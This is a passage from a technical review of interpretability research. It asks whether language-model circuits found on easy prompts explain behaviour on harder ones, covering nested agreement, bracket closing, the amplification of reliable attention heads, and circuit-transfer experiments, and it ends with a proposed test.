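*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies agreement in a much smaller model, a transformer with two layers and one head per layer, trained on template sentences. In three training runs, agreement depended on the second layer's attention from the verb's position to the subject, and blocking this one connection reduced accuracy to about 50 per cent. In a fourth run, some of the information about the subject passed through the first layer. The model did not need the number of attractors to choose the verb, although a classifier could read that number from the activations.

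A single head of this kind could produce the nested error without losing any information. Suppose, using invented values, that after "The boys that the father under the trees" the head gives "father" 0.45 of its attention, "boys" 0.35 and "trees" 0.20, and that it copies +1 for a singular noun and −1 for a plural one. The result is 0.45 − 0.35 − 0.20 = −0.10, which favours the incorrect plural "watch". With "tree" instead of "trees", the result is +0.30, and the model answers correctly. If examples in the prompt raised the share of "father" to 0.60 and lowered the others to match, even the version with "trees" would give +0.20. The same components would be used in all three cases, and the examples would change only the attention weights. Nobody appears to have checked whether this happens by patching each noun's number separately in a transformer that is about to produce the inner verb.

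One study of GPT-2 small found a larger circuit for more complicated sentences, but the complications added new requirements, such as choosing the right tense, rather than deeper nesting. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) reports a circuit of 12 attention heads for sentences with one named subject, such as "Alice walks". When plural subjects, negation, pronouns, irregular verbs and other complications were combined, the circuit had 125 of the model's 144 heads. The circuits also performed poorly. The one for plural subjects, for example, was right 53 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the full model. Africa warns that the search added heads one by one and could have missed heads that work only in combination.

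### Sensible and absurd sentences at six depths

Agreement tests rarely go beyond one or two levels of nesting. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, by Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), introduces CenterBench, a set of 9,720 questions about 360 sentences with one to six levels of nesting. Half of the sentences describe plausible events, as in "The cat that the mouse evaded pounced". The other half have the same structure but pair each noun with another noun's usual verb, as in "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted".

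Every noun gets six questions. The easy ones ask who did what, the medium ones ask how many entities there are or require following a link between clauses, and the hard ones ask about causes and consequences. A model that used only the grammar should do equally well on both halves.

Madhusudan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from late 2024 or 2025. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, accuracy fell from around 80 per cent at depth one to between 24 and 52 per cent at depth six. Averaged over models and questions, accuracy was about the same for plausible and implausible sentences at depths one and two. From depth three it was higher for plausible sentences, and by depth six the gap exceeded 9 percentage points.

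The change is larger and more gradual than the average shows. The table gives Claude's accuracy on the easy questions with and without extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

| Depth | Plausible (%) | Implausible (%) | Plausible, thinking (%) | Implausible, thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 | 95.4 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| 2 | 88.4 | 81.8 | 99.5 | 93.4 |
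| 3 | 84.1 | 66.9 | 97.9 | 93.4 |
| 4 | 87.0 | 53.0 | 97.4 | 93.4 |
| 5 | 83.9 | 51.0 | 99.5 | 93.1 |
| 6 | 80.9 | 43.0 | 94.6 | 91.9 |

When Claude answered the easy questions without thinking, it already scored higher on plausible sentences than on implausible ones, by about 4 points at depth one and 7 at depth two. This gap did not show in Claude's overall score because on the hard questions it scored higher on implausible sentences, by 7 points at depth one and 3 at depth two. So on the easy questions, depth three continued a widening gap rather than marking a switch to a new method.

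The most natural explanation is that the models fall back on meaning. When a model can no longer work out which verb belongs to which noun, it can still guess that a cat pounced and a horse neighed. The guess is often right in a plausible sentence and wrong in an implausible one. Gemini did this in one of its written reasoning traces. Asked about a bicycle, it chose "cycled around" because that made sense, although the structure of the sentence required "orbited". On questions about the consequences of an entity's actions, where familiar associations can mislead, the models did slightly better on implausible sentences (20.4 per cent) than on plausible ones (14.8 per cent).

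On the easy questions, extended thinking almost removed the gap between Claude's scores on plausible and implausible sentences, perhaps because it let the model pair nouns and verbs one at a time. But it created a gap on the medium questions at depth six, where thinking raised Claude's score from 55.7 to 84.1 per cent on plausible sentences and only from 57.4 to 71.0 per cent on implausible ones.

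A pilot with 24 volunteers found no steady trend in accuracy as depth increased. On plausible sentences, accuracy was 83, 67, 39 and 72 per cent at depths one to four. Only three people answered questions about each sentence, and each depth had one sentence of each kind, so these differences may reflect the particular sentences more than depth.

CenterBench measures only answers, and several arrangements of circuits could produce the same ones. The association between horses and neighing might contribute to every answer but affect the outcome only as the grammatical signal weakens, which would be reweighting. A separate mechanism might take over in deep sentences, which would be replacement. Or there might be no separate mechanism for meaning, and the heads that connect nouns with verbs could match familiar pairs more reliably, making more mistakes on unfamiliar ones as the number of candidates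 grows. The two halves of the benchmark also use different words, and verbs such as "echolocated" could cause difficulties of their own.

Patching could distinguish between some of these possibilities in a model with public weights, such as DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could give the model "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted", ask what the horse did, and patch in the vector for "lion" at the word "horse". This would keep the sentence structure but remove the association with neighing. If the logit of "neighed" fell even at depth one, where the model answers correctly, the association must already be active in easy sentences. If it fell only in deeper sentences, replacement would be the better explanation.

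## More closing brackets in code

A line of code that begins "print(str(str(819" needs three closing brackets. These brackets are all alike, so a model only has to get their number right, whereas in nested clauses it has to match each verb to its own subject. *Failure by Interference* tested this on seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each prompt had a comment, such as "#print the string 819", and an unfinished line of Python that needed one to four closing brackets. The models have a single token for each number of closing brackets, so they choose the number in one step. The table shows how often they chose correctly.

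| Model | One (%) | Two (%) | Three (%) | Four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100 | 100 | 49 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 100 | 100 | 93 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 100 | 100 | 88 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama2-7b | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 99 | 100 | 98 | 87 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100 | 100 | 100 | 83 |

With three brackets, only GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL fail often. With four, only CodeLlama and Pythia usually succeed. Prompts that need the same number of brackets differ only in the three-digit number, so each figure describes a single template. This may be why so many figures are close to 0 or 100.

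### Scoring components by the token they promote

To find the source of the errors, the researchers applied the logit lens to the output of each attention head and MLP neuron at the last token. This measures how much each component adds to each token's logit. They counted a component as correct on a prompt if it added at least as much to the right token's logit as to those of each of the other three bracket tokens. They counted it as accurate on a version of the task (one, two, three or four brackets) if it was correct on at least 70 per cent of the prompts.

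The next table shows how many components were accurate on exactly one, two, three or four versions. No neuron was accurate on more than two versions.

| Model | Heads: one | Heads: two | Heads: three | Heads: four | Neurons: one | Neurons: two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 155 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 235 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 18 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 365 | 1 |
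| GPT-2 XL | 38 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 626 | 3 |
| Llama2-7b | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 391 | 5 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 27 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 852 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 23 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1,893 | 2 |

The researchers say that a component accurate on more than one version implements a sound mechanism, and they call less reliable components faulty. In most models, fewer components were accurate on the versions with more brackets. In Pythia, for example, 18 heads were accurate on one bracket, seven on two brackets, four on three and two on four.

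GPT-2 XL does not fit this pattern. It has 15 heads that are accurate on four brackets, more than on one or three, yet it never closed four brackets correctly. Pythia has two such heads and closed four brackets correctly 83 per cent of the time. One possible reason is that a head favouring "))))" on every prompt would be perfectly accurate on the four-bracket version without responding to the brackets in the prompt. Accuracy on a single version is therefore weak evidence that a head counts brackets.

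A second score measures how selective a component is. A component counts as promoting a token if it adds at least half as much to that token's logit as to the logit it raises most. Suppose that on a three-bracket prompt a head adds 2.0 to the logit of ")))" and 1.5 to the logit of "))))". The head is correct by the first score, but it also promotes a wrong answer, which the researchers call noisy promotion. A few components promoted the right token on most of the prompts where it was the answer, but none promoted a token only when it was right.

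### A head that beats its model

Only one component, head 0 in layer 30 of CodeLlama-7b (L30H0), is accurate on all four versions. It was correct on almost every prompt, while the full model averaged 96 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the head, which only had to rank four tokens rather than choose from the whole vocabulary as the model did.

L30H0 attends mainly to the name of the first function whose bracket is still open, here "print". That token comes before all the brackets, and attention only reaches backwards, so its vector cannot encode how many there are. The head must get the number from its weaker attention to later tokens or from changes in how it divides its attention, but the paper does not establish which.

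CodeLlama was made by training Llama2-7b further on code. Llama2-7b has a head in the same place, but it is accurate only on two and three brackets. The training on code may have extended this head to the other two versions of the task.

A neuron is more limited than a head because it always writes the same vector $v$ to the residual stream, multiplied by a coefficient $m$ that depends on the prompt. It therefore adds $m\,v^\top u_t$ to the logit of token $t$, where $u_t$ is that token's column of the unembedding. The size of $m$ doesn't affect which of the four bracket tokens the neuron raises most relative to the others, but changing the sign of $m$ reverses their order, so only two of the four can ever come first.

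Neuron 11 in layer 19 of CodeLlama promotes different tokens depending on the sign of its coefficient. Its vector points away from ")" and towards both ")))" and "))))". The coefficient averages −1.04 on one-bracket prompts, which promotes ")", and 1.29 on four-bracket prompts, which promotes "))))" but also ")))".

### Outvoted by noisier components

The researchers conclude that models fail because many noisy components together outweigh a few reliable ones. Suppose that on a four-bracket prompt, a reliable head adds 2.0 to the logit of "))))" and 0.5 to that of ")))", while 20 noisy components each add 0.2 to the logit of "))))" and 0.3 to that of ")))". The totals are 6.0 and 6.5, so the model closes only three brackets. Multiplying the head's output by 1.5 changes the totals to 7.0 and 6.75, so the model correctly closes all four.

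This would be reweighting. The reliable heads might add less on harder prompts, or the noisy components might add more. The accuracy scores cannot show which happens, because they record which token a component favours but not by how much.

The researchers also searched for circuits by patching, and those results look more like growth. They kept every MLP layer and counted a head separately at each token position. The Pythia circuits had 6 heads for one bracket, 5 for two, 146 for three and 157 for four. In GPT-2 Small, the number rose from 1 head for two brackets to 1,264 for three. But the increase is not steady in CodeLlama, where the counts for one to four brackets were 31, 23, 5 and 152. A large circuit could also result from many small contributions that nearly cancel out, because leaving out any of them can change the result.

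The GPT-2 models are a harder test of the idea that a sound mechanism exists but is outweighed by other components, because none of them has a component that is accurate on all four versions. The best support comes from GPT-2 XL. One of its heads is accurate on one, two and three brackets, but the full model got every three-bracket prompt wrong, so a reliable signal was present without determining the answer.

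The evidence is weaker for four brackets. GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium each have one head that is accurate on the four-bracket version but on no other. That head could be favoring "))))" whatever the input. These two models may therefore lack a sound mechanism for four brackets, rather than having one that noise hides.

### Amplifying the reliable heads

To test their explanation, the researchers ranked the components by how many versions of the task each was accurate on, then by how reliably each promoted the right token. They multiplied the outputs of the highest-ranked components by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0. They call this method RASTEER, for ranking and steering. For each model, they amplified the same heads at every token and on every version.

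In GPT-2 XL, amplifying ten heads raised accuracy on three and four brackets from 0 to about 100 per cent. With up to 60 heads amplified, every model reached about 100 per cent on all versions of the task, except GPT-2 Small on four brackets. The researchers could not explain this exception, since GPT-2 Medium has as many heads that are accurate on four brackets and its top heads are about as noisy. Amplifying neurons helped much less. On three brackets in GPT-2 XL, amplifying 60 neurons made no difference, while amplifying five heads raised accuracy to 100 per cent.

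General coding ability changed little. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, amplifying 20 heads raised Llama2-7b's score from 11.6 to 17.1 per cent. CodeLlama solved one fewer problem and Pythia solved one more. Amplifying up to 60 heads lowered CodeLlama's and Pythia's scores by 1 to 1.5 points.

The researchers also tried the method on arithmetic, using 30 heads. Pythia's accuracy rose from 14.4 to 34.7 per cent on multiplication and from 19.9 to 34.8 per cent on division. Llama3-8b gained 6 points on multiplication and at most 2 on the other operations. GPT-2 XL improved only on division and still got every addition and subtraction wrong. Even on multiplication, where it gained most, Pythia still got about two-thirds of the problems wrong, so it is unlikely that the method amplified an exact procedure already in the model. Strengthening the better rules in a bag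 of heuristics could produce the same partial improvement.

### What the gains prove

The intervention on each model did not depend on the right answer, so its success shows that most of the failing models already had enough information about the number of brackets to choose correctly. That information may not have come from the heads the researchers amplified.

In GPT-2 Medium, amplifying ten heads raised four-bracket accuracy to about 100 per cent. Eight of the heads were accurate on only one version of the task, and the other two were not accurate on four brackets. Correcting a bias could have the same effect as strengthening a counting mechanism. Suppose the logit of "))))" is 1 below that of ")))" on four-bracket prompts and 5 below it on three-bracket prompts. The model distinguishes the two cases but always predicts three brackets. Heads that add a constant 3 to the logit of "))))"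 would make both answers correct without counting brackets.

In Pythia, two sets of four heads, with no head in common, each raised accuracy to about 100 per cent. Since either set can restore the answer, a set that does so is not necessarily the one the model normally relies on.

Amplifying a head can lower accuracy even when the head matters for the task. Adding five heads from the patching circuit that act at earlier tokens to the amplified set reduced GPT-2 Medium's accuracy from about 100 to 4 per cent. Weakening the noisy components and leaving the reliable ones unchanged would be a more direct test of whether noisy components cause the errors.

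### A count that fades in long lists

A bracket counter can also fail when no other components compete with it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code while keeping nearly all their weights at zero, which leaves few connections to trace. One task was to close a list with "]", or with "]]" if it was nested inside another list.

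In this circuit, one head attends about equally to all earlier tokens and averages a signal that marks opening brackets. With $b$ opening brackets in $n$ tokens, the result is proportional to $b/n$. A later head promotes "]]" if the result is above a threshold. For example, two opening brackets in ten tokens give 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates nested lists from flat ones. But if the nested list has 20 tokens, its value falls to 0.1, below the threshold, and the model closes only one bracket.

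Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict this failure and then confirmed it in the full model. They also made the model close a flat list with one bracket too many by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it. The model uses the same mechanism for short and long lists, but longer lists dilute its signal. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, which suggests that they average too, though Gao and colleagues did not trace those models' circuits. The prompts in *Failure by Interference* are all short, so dilution is unlikely to explain the errors there.

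### Attention patterns that mislead

Much of the theory about brackets concerns Dyck languages, artificial languages that contain only correctly balanced strings. With several types of bracket, "([])" is valid and "([)]" is not. Researchers usually limit the nesting depth. To predict a closing bracket, a model needs the type of the most recent bracket still open, and the obvious method is for an attention head to attend to that bracket.

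Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that a two-layer transformer can solve the task while attending equally to every token. Suppose the first layer labels each bracket with its type and depth, and let $u(x)$ be what bracket $x$ adds to the sum in the second layer. The method works if

$$u(\text{opening}) + u(\text{closing}) = 0$$

for every matching pair. In "([]{", the square brackets cancel out, which leaves "(" at depth one and "{" at depth two. The second layer's MLP can then pick out the deeper one and predict "}". Nothing in the attention weights would reveal that the model keeps track of open brackets.

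Trained models also varied widely in their attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained each design from 40 random starting points, with two types of bracket and up to four levels of nesting. All the models were at least 97 per cent accurate on strings like those in training, but on one test string the squared difference between two models' attention patterns averaged about 2.2, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. Wen and colleagues also proved that two transformers can share an identical weight matrix and still compute different things, though this does not show that trained models often do. Their warning applies to inspecting single parts in isolation, and they say it does not contradict work that traces whole circuits.

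The warning applies in part to L30H0, whose attention to "print" does not explain how it gets the number right. The researchers did measure what the head adds to the output, but separately from the rest of the network.

Later studies found that attention can be informative if researchers test its effect. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* trained two-layer models on 20 to 40 types of bracket, nested up to 18 levels deep. In the harder versions, the second layer gave over 98 per cent of its attention to the most recent open bracket. Blocking that connection lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by about 1. In one training run, the model used the first layer instead.

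Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small models to judge whether strings with one type of bracket were valid. Models could fit the training data by checking either that there were equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or that the brackets were nested correctly. Models with attention heads that tracked nesting errors in familiar strings were more likely to apply the nesting rule to new strings where the two rules gave different answers. But when Li and colleagues made all attention uniform, models with the more common kind of these heads became better at applying the nesting rule, so the heads predicted use of the rule even though they interfered with it.

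Some of the one-layer models used a fallback heuristic on the new strings, accepting any that began with an opening bracket. This heuristic had no detectable effect on familiar strings.

Noise can also change the answer inside a single head. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer models on strings with up to ten levels of nesting. On deeper strings, accuracy on distant pairs fell to about 75 per cent. When they forced the second layer to attend only to its highest-scoring token, accuracy rose slightly, particularly at the greatest depths. In some errors, the correct bracket received the most attention, but attention to other tokens changed the answer.

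## Does a circuit found on easy cases explain the hard ones?

Most of the studies so far compared circuits or errors on easy and hard prompts without testing a circuit found on one kind of prompt on the other. Rai and colleagues ran this test. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, searched for a circuit on each, and measured how well it reproduced the model's behaviour on other variants of the same task.

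### Thirty-two variants of four tasks

The four tasks were completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", naming the object in one of up to eight boxes, addition, and continuing a repeated list of names. The models were GPT-2 Small and the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each model, Rai and colleagues left out the tasks it did badly, so they used only Llama for addition and did not use GPT-2 Small for the box task.

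They used EAP-IG on 600 prompts per variant, kept the top 5 per cent of edges as the circuit, and tested it on another 200 prompts. To judge whether the circuit $C_i$ from variant $i$ transfers to variant $j$, they compared it with variant $j$'s own circuit on the same test prompts $D_j$:

$$\Delta_{i\to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j),$$

where $f$ is faithfulness. Transfer fails if this shortfall is larger than the noise. They estimated the noise by repeatedly resampling the 200 test prompts and rescoring the same circuit. Its median across variants was 0.056.

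The comparison covered 136 pairs of variants that differed in one respect. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one transferred in 86, and neither did in 7. The table groups the pairs by what changed between the two variants.

| What differs | Pairs | Neither circuit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity (more people, boxes or numbers, a longer pattern, or an extra sentence) | 61 | 1 |
| Place in the list of the box in the question | 56 | 3 |
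| Wording or subject | 19 | 3 |

All three failures in the last row, one in each model, come from replacing names with labels such as "Person X". The only failure in the first row is in Llama, between sentences with three people and sentences with two people plus an extra clause about one of them. Neither type is simply a harder version of the other. So for every easy variant and its harder version, at least one circuit transferred. This is evidence against complete replacement, at least up to three people or eight boxes.

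### From hard to easy, but not back

In a typical three-person sentence, Mary, John and Sam go to the store, John and Mary give a drink to someone, and the model has to complete the clause with "Sam". In all three models, the three-person circuit transferred to two-person sentences, but the two-person circuit did not transfer to three-person sentences.

| Model | Two-person circuit on three-person sentences | Three-person circuit on the same sentences | Three-person circuit on two-person sentences | Two-person circuit on the same sentences |
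|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Llama's result is the clearest of the three, and errors cannot explain it because Llama completed every sentence of both kinds correctly. GPT-2 Small was right on only 61 per cent of the three-person sentences, but Rai and colleagues found the same direction of transfer when they patched each of the model's edges directly instead of estimating the effects.

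The box task shows a similar tendency. Comparing each pair of list lengths from two to eight boxes in two models gives 42 comparisons. In 23 of them, the shorter list's circuit scored at least 0.1 lower on the longer list than the longer list's own circuit did. The longer list's circuit fell that far short on the shorter list in only 5.

Some of these successes are doubtful, because a circuit fails the test only if its faithfulness is too low. In Qwen, the eight-box circuit had a faithfulness of 1.98 on two-box lists, which means its preference for the right answer, measured relative to the empty circuit, was nearly twice the full model's. It passed the test without reproducing the model's behaviour. The shorter lists were also harder for Qwen, judged by accuracy, since it was right on only 68 per cent of two-box prompts, compared with 98 per cent of five-box prompts.

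For addition, by contrast, Llama's circuits for sums of two and three numbers worked equally well on each other's problems, with a faithfulness of 0.93 on two-number sums and 0.90 on three-number sums, even though their edge overlap was only 0.36. Models also seem to reuse circuits when continuing a list of names. In the harder versions, the prompt contains two similar lists, and the model has to look further back to know which one to continue. Llama's accuracy fell from 100 to 81 per cent as the pattern got longer, but all the circuits transferred in both directions, as they did in the other two models.

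Edge overlap predicts transfer poorly. The median overlap was 0.54 when both circuits transferred, 0.55 when one did, and 0.45 when neither did. Even two searches on separate halves of a single variant's prompts found circuits with an overlap of only 0.58, while random circuits of the same size would have an overlap of 0.026.

### Two explanations of one-way transfer

If a circuit grows as the task gets harder, the hard circuit contains the easy circuit plus extra components. It can therefore handle easy prompts, but the easy circuit would not transfer to hard prompts because it lacks components they need.

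Partial replacement can produce the same result. Suppose the model uses the easy-prompt mechanism on 60 per cent of the hard prompts and a different mechanism on the rest. A search that averages over all the hard prompts can find a circuit containing both mechanisms. That circuit still works on the easy prompts, but the easy circuit works on only 60 per cent of the hard ones.

The average faithfulness score may not distinguish growth from partial replacement. If the full model prefers the right answer equally strongly on every hard prompt, partial replacement in this example gives the easy circuit an average faithfulness of 0.6. Growth gives the same average if the original components supply 60 per cent of the preference on each prompt. But the scores for individual prompts would all be near 0.6 under growth, whereas under partial replacement some would be near 1 and others near 0.

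Reweighting can also look like growth here. If a second mechanism falls just below the cut-off on easy prompts, the easy circuit excludes it and recovers only part of the preference on each hard prompt. Disabling the extra components on easy prompts would distinguish reweighting from growth.

### The first box and the eighth

Rai and colleagues also kept the list at eight boxes and changed only which box the question was about. In Qwen, the circuit for the first box had a faithfulness of 0.80 on its own prompts and between 0.68 and 0.89 on questions about the second to seventh boxes. On questions about the eighth, it scored 0.27, while the eighth box's own circuit scored 0.93. (The paper's text gives 0.93 as the first circuit's score on its own prompts, but its detailed results give 0.80.)

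The edges changed more gradually. Circuits for neighbouring boxes overlapped by 0.60 to 0.76, and those for the first and eighth boxes by 0.41. In Qwen, transfer succeeded in the other direction, with the eighth box's circuit scoring 1.22 on questions about the first. In Llama, transfer between these two boxes failed in both directions. Part of the reason may be that the three binding mechanisms vary in strength along a list, but the transfer test does not identify which mechanism a circuit contains.

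This is a problem for any comparison of short and long lists. If questions are spread evenly over the boxes, the last box is the subject of half the questions about a two-box list but only an eighth of those about an eight-box list. The two circuits could then differ even if the model treated the last box the same way at both lengths.

### One circuit for two mechanisms

Rai and colleagues mixed prompts from different tasks to test whether a single search can combine mechanisms. In Llama, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box task, while the box circuit scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. A search on an equal mixture of the two tasks found one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Of its edges, 55 per cent were only in the box circuit, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 28 per cent in both, and 2 per cent in neither.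 High faithfulness therefore does not show that a circuit has a single mechanism.

A circuit found on an unequal mixture of prompts can still be faithful on the smaller group. In GPT-2 Small, Rai and colleagues varied the proportions of sentences about giving and lists of names. When the sentences made up 30 per cent of the prompts, the circuit found on the mixture was 88 per cent as faithful on them as a circuit found on those sentences alone. At 40 per cent, the two circuits were equally faithful on the sentences. By the same reasoning, researchers could find one faithful circuit for a set of hard prompts even if the model handled a third of them differently.

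A search on prompts that use two different mechanisms does not always find a circuit that contains both. With a simpler version of the search, which does not average the gradient over several points, the circuit from the mixture of addition and box prompts scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on boxes. A search on hard prompts could miss a second mechanism in the same way.

### Grouping prompts before the search

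Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts before looking for circuits, which they call data-driven circuit discovery. They score every edge on each prompt separately and keep the highest-scoring edges that together account for 99 per cent of the total. They record which edges were kept for each prompt as a list of ones and zeros, then compress that list to 20 numbers. Finally, they use a standard clustering method to group prompts with similar patterns and EAP-IG to find a circuit for each group.

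On mixtures of tasks, the method produced groups that each contained prompts from only one task, in all three models, although it had no access to the task labels. Circuits found on these groups worked well on prompts of the same kind and poorly on others, while circuits found on random groups worked about equally well on all prompts.

Separating variants within a task was harder. The automatic rule for choosing the number of groups typically chose ten when there were two or three variants, so Rai and colleagues supplied the right number. The three-person sentences then formed their own group in all three models. In the box task, the groups matched list length only loosely. When the prompts differed in which box the question was about, the method isolated prompts about the first and last boxes but mixed those about the boxes in between.

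Problems that the method puts in separate groups may still share a mechanism. In Llama, the method perfectly separated sums of two numbers from sums of three, yet the circuit found on each group worked as well on the other group as that group's own circuit. The method may have separated them because their prompts were laid out differently. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses, and it is still necessary to test each group's circuit on the other groups.

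### Circuits from one example to the next

The scores these groups depend on can vary between prompts of equal difficulty. Li and Subramani measured this in five models on six tasks. They took the top-scoring 10 per cent of components as the circuit for each of 1,000 examples, then formed a task circuit from the components that appeared in at least half of those circuits. The task circuit typically covered 88.6 per cent of an individual example's circuit when the components were attention heads and whole MLP layers, but only 3.9 per cent when they were individual neurons.

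Heads and MLP layers recur across circuits partly because many tasks use them. Disabling a task's own circuit of heads and MLP layers lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit did. For circuits of neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. A study of heads and MLP layers may therefore find the same components on easy and hard prompts because almost every task relies on them. With neurons, even two equally easy prompts may appear to have different circuits.

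Two of the tasks, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, contain multiple-choice science questions, and the Challenge questions require more complex reasoning. Their circuits overlapped by 0.76 to 0.96 for heads and MLP layers, and by 0.35 to 0.56 for neurons. No other pair of tasks had a neuron overlap above 0.19.

This looks like substantial reuse, but the search is limited because the corrupted prompts contain the same question with only the answer options reordered. A component that recalls the relevant scientific fact may do nearly the same thing in both prompts, which would give it a low score. The search is better at finding components that choose the right letter, and choosing the letter may not be what makes a Challenge question difficult.

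The attribution method can affect which components appear in a circuit more than the task does. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which also multiplies the change in an activation by a gradient but modifies how that gradient passes back through the network. When the two methods were applied to the same task, their circuits of heads and MLP layers had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits of different tasks. EAP-IG also selected more components from early layers, so researchers should check with a second method before concluding that harder prompts use deeper layers.

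### One algorithm, changing heads

A circuit's mechanism may stay the same even when its components really do change. Tigges and colleagues followed circuits in Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of training. After about 4 billion tokens, one head in the 160-million-parameter model began copying the right name in sentences about Mary and John, but it abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. The model could still do the task because other heads compensated.

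To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues first worked out its steps at the end of training. Some heads detect the repeated name, "John". Others use this information to steer attention away from "John", and the last heads copy "Mary" or lower the logit of "John". They then used patching to measure how much each step contributed at earlier points in training.

Each step's contribution stayed stable once the circuit had formed. The last group of heads accounted for more than 70 per cent of the effect measured at that step, and the figures for the earlier steps were generally above 50 per cent. Circuit size, however, sometimes fluctuated considerably, with no clear pattern across models or tasks. The algorithm's stability was checked on only one of the four tasks, but this is enough to show that a change in heads or circuit size does not by itself imply a new mechanism.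 The same approach could work for difficulty if researchers measured each step's contribution as they added people to the sentence.

### Cut-offs, long prompts and wrong answers

The rule for choosing a circuit's size can create or hide a difference between the circuits for easy and hard prompts. Suppose the model's preference for the right answer scores 5 on easy prompts and 1 on hard ones, and an empty circuit scores 0. With the 80 per cent threshold that Tigges and colleagues used, the target falls from 4 to 0.8, which a few strong components might reach alone. The circuit would then shrink even if every component still did the same job. The transfer tests avoid this by fixing the circuit's size, but that hides any growth in the number of edges, though Rai and colleagues also measured faithfulness at other sizes.

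Longer prompts can also change how components rank. Li and Subramani add up each component's scores over all the tokens in the prompt. Suppose one component scores 0.5 at the last token and another scores 0.1 for each item in a list. The second component ranks below the first when the list has two items, with a total of 0.2, but above it when the list has eight, with a total of 0.8, even though neither component has changed what it does. This matters most when the corrupted prompt changes many tokens, because a component scores zero at any token where its activation is the same in both prompts.

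Rai and colleagues tested sentences with an extra clause that introduced no new person, "Mary was talking on the phone". In Llama, the circuit found on the shorter sentences scored 0.83 on the longer ones, compared with 0.98 for the circuit found on the longer sentences. The longer sentences' circuit transferred to the shorter ones, the same one-way pattern that adding a person had produced. In GPT-2 Small, transfer ran in the opposite direction. The clause repeats Mary's name, so it does more than lengthen the sentence, but the result shows that one-way transfer can occur without more people to keep track of.

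A circuit's faithfulness score can also be inflated when the model gets some of the hard prompts wrong. Suppose a model prefers the right answer by 2 on 60 per cent of the hard prompts and the wrong one by 2 on the rest, so its average preference for the right answer is 0.4. If the empty circuit scores −1, a circuit that prefers the right answer by 2 on every prompt has a faithfulness of (2 + 1) / (0.4 + 1), or about 2.1. This circuit performs the task better than the model does but explains none of the model's errors. Keeping only the prompts the model gets right would avoid the inflated score, but it would also remove many of the cases in which a fallback heuristic determines the answer.

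Finally, the noise estimate in the transfer tests accounts for the choice of test prompts but not for the search, whose results also vary from sample to sample. Some failures barely exceeded the noise. In Qwen, for example, the circuit for the eighth box fell short by 0.059 on questions about the fourth box, where the threshold was 0.053. Repeating the search could change that result.

### A test that could separate the four outcomes

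The box task in Llama 3.1 8B would be a good place to start, because the model scored at least 95 per cent in every accuracy result Rai and colleagues report for lettered boxes separated by commas. Researchers could use lists of 4, 8, 16 and 32 boxes, padding the shorter ones with neutral sentences so that all the prompts were the same length. The main questions would be about a box halfway down the list, and separate tests would cover the first and last boxes. For every list length, the corrupted prompt would differ from the original only in which box the question named.

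Researchers would search for circuits in several samples at each length, using two attribution methods, and check the highest-scoring edges by patching them directly. They would count a difference between lengths only if it was larger than the differences between samples of the same length.

The next step would be to divide the components into two sets. Set A would contain the components in the circuit for four boxes, and set B would contain those that appear only in the circuits for longer lists. Both would leave out components that the model also uses for unrelated tasks, since disabling these could damage any mechanism. The researchers would then disable each set in the full model and measure how far the right answer's logit fell relative to the other objects' logits. They would also disable both sets together, in case one compensates for the loss of the other.

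| Outcome | Disabling A on short lists | Disabling B on short lists | Disabling A on long lists | Disabling B on long lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | Large effect | No effect | Large effect | No effect |
| Growth | Large effect | No effect | Large effect | Large effect |
| Replacement | Large effect | No effect | No effect | Large effect |
| Reweighting | Large effect | Some effect | Smaller effect | Larger effect |

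The researchers would look at these effects prompt by prompt. If disabling A had a large effect on some long lists and none on others, the model would be using a different mechanism for some of those lists, even if the average across prompts made the circuit appear to grow.

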